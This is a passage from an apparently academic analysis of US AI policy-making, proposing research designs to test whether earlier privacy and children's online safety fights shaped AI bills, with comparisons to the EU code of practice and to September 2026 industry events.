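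Sponsorship records could help separate the influence of earlier platform fights from that of party ideology and rivalry with China. A researcher could compare members of Congress who had worked on the Kids Online Safety Act or privacy bills with members who had not, matching them by party, voting record and the industries in their states. If the earlier fights matter, the first group should more often sponsor AI bills that include a duty of care or a right to sue. Party ideology and rivalry with China would not explain that difference. However, a general distrust of companies may have drawn some members to both subjects. Committee assignments would help address this problem, because party leaders choose them and new members do not always get the committee they requested.

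Comparing states could also test the subsystem theory. If one legislature sends its AI bills to the committee that wrote its privacy law and another sends similar bills to a public safety committee, the theory predicts that the first will produce rules about data and discrimination and the second will pay more attention to weapons and accidents. Researchers could start with the committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied and record which members had worked on privacy or children's safety. They could also run the bills through the kind of software that Hildén used on GDPR to find which clauses came from older laws. The dockets that Tran and colleagues studied could show which campaign groups took part in earlier platform fights.

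The best test of the effect on attention would reverse the Hoes and Gilardi experiment and require participants to make trade-offs. Some legislative staff could read about chatbots and children and others about escaped AI agents, and then each could divide ten hearing dates among AI subjects. The fixed number of dates would force them to choose, whereas people who only rate their concern can give every danger a high score.

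Until someone does this work, Europe is the most useful natural comparison, and it counts against a strong version of the distortion argument. The EU had the longest experience with data protection law, and its digital rights groups were well organised. If inherited causes reliably pushed out catastrophic risk, they should have done so there. Yet the code of practice required companies to assess risks from weapons and loss of control, and left assessing discrimination optional. The comparison is imperfect because independent experts, rather than elected legislators, wrote the code. Legislators did choose the subjects in the Senate in May 2023, and eight of the 13 opening questions there were about older internet disputes.

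The events of September 2026 also support this view. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau and colleagues. Within weeks, people from the AI companies had put extreme risks at the centre of American technology policy without needing the platform campaigners' help. Congress still passed no safety law that month. There, the Senate's long-standing practice of letting one member stop a bill from passing quickly mattered more than the attention the subject was getting.
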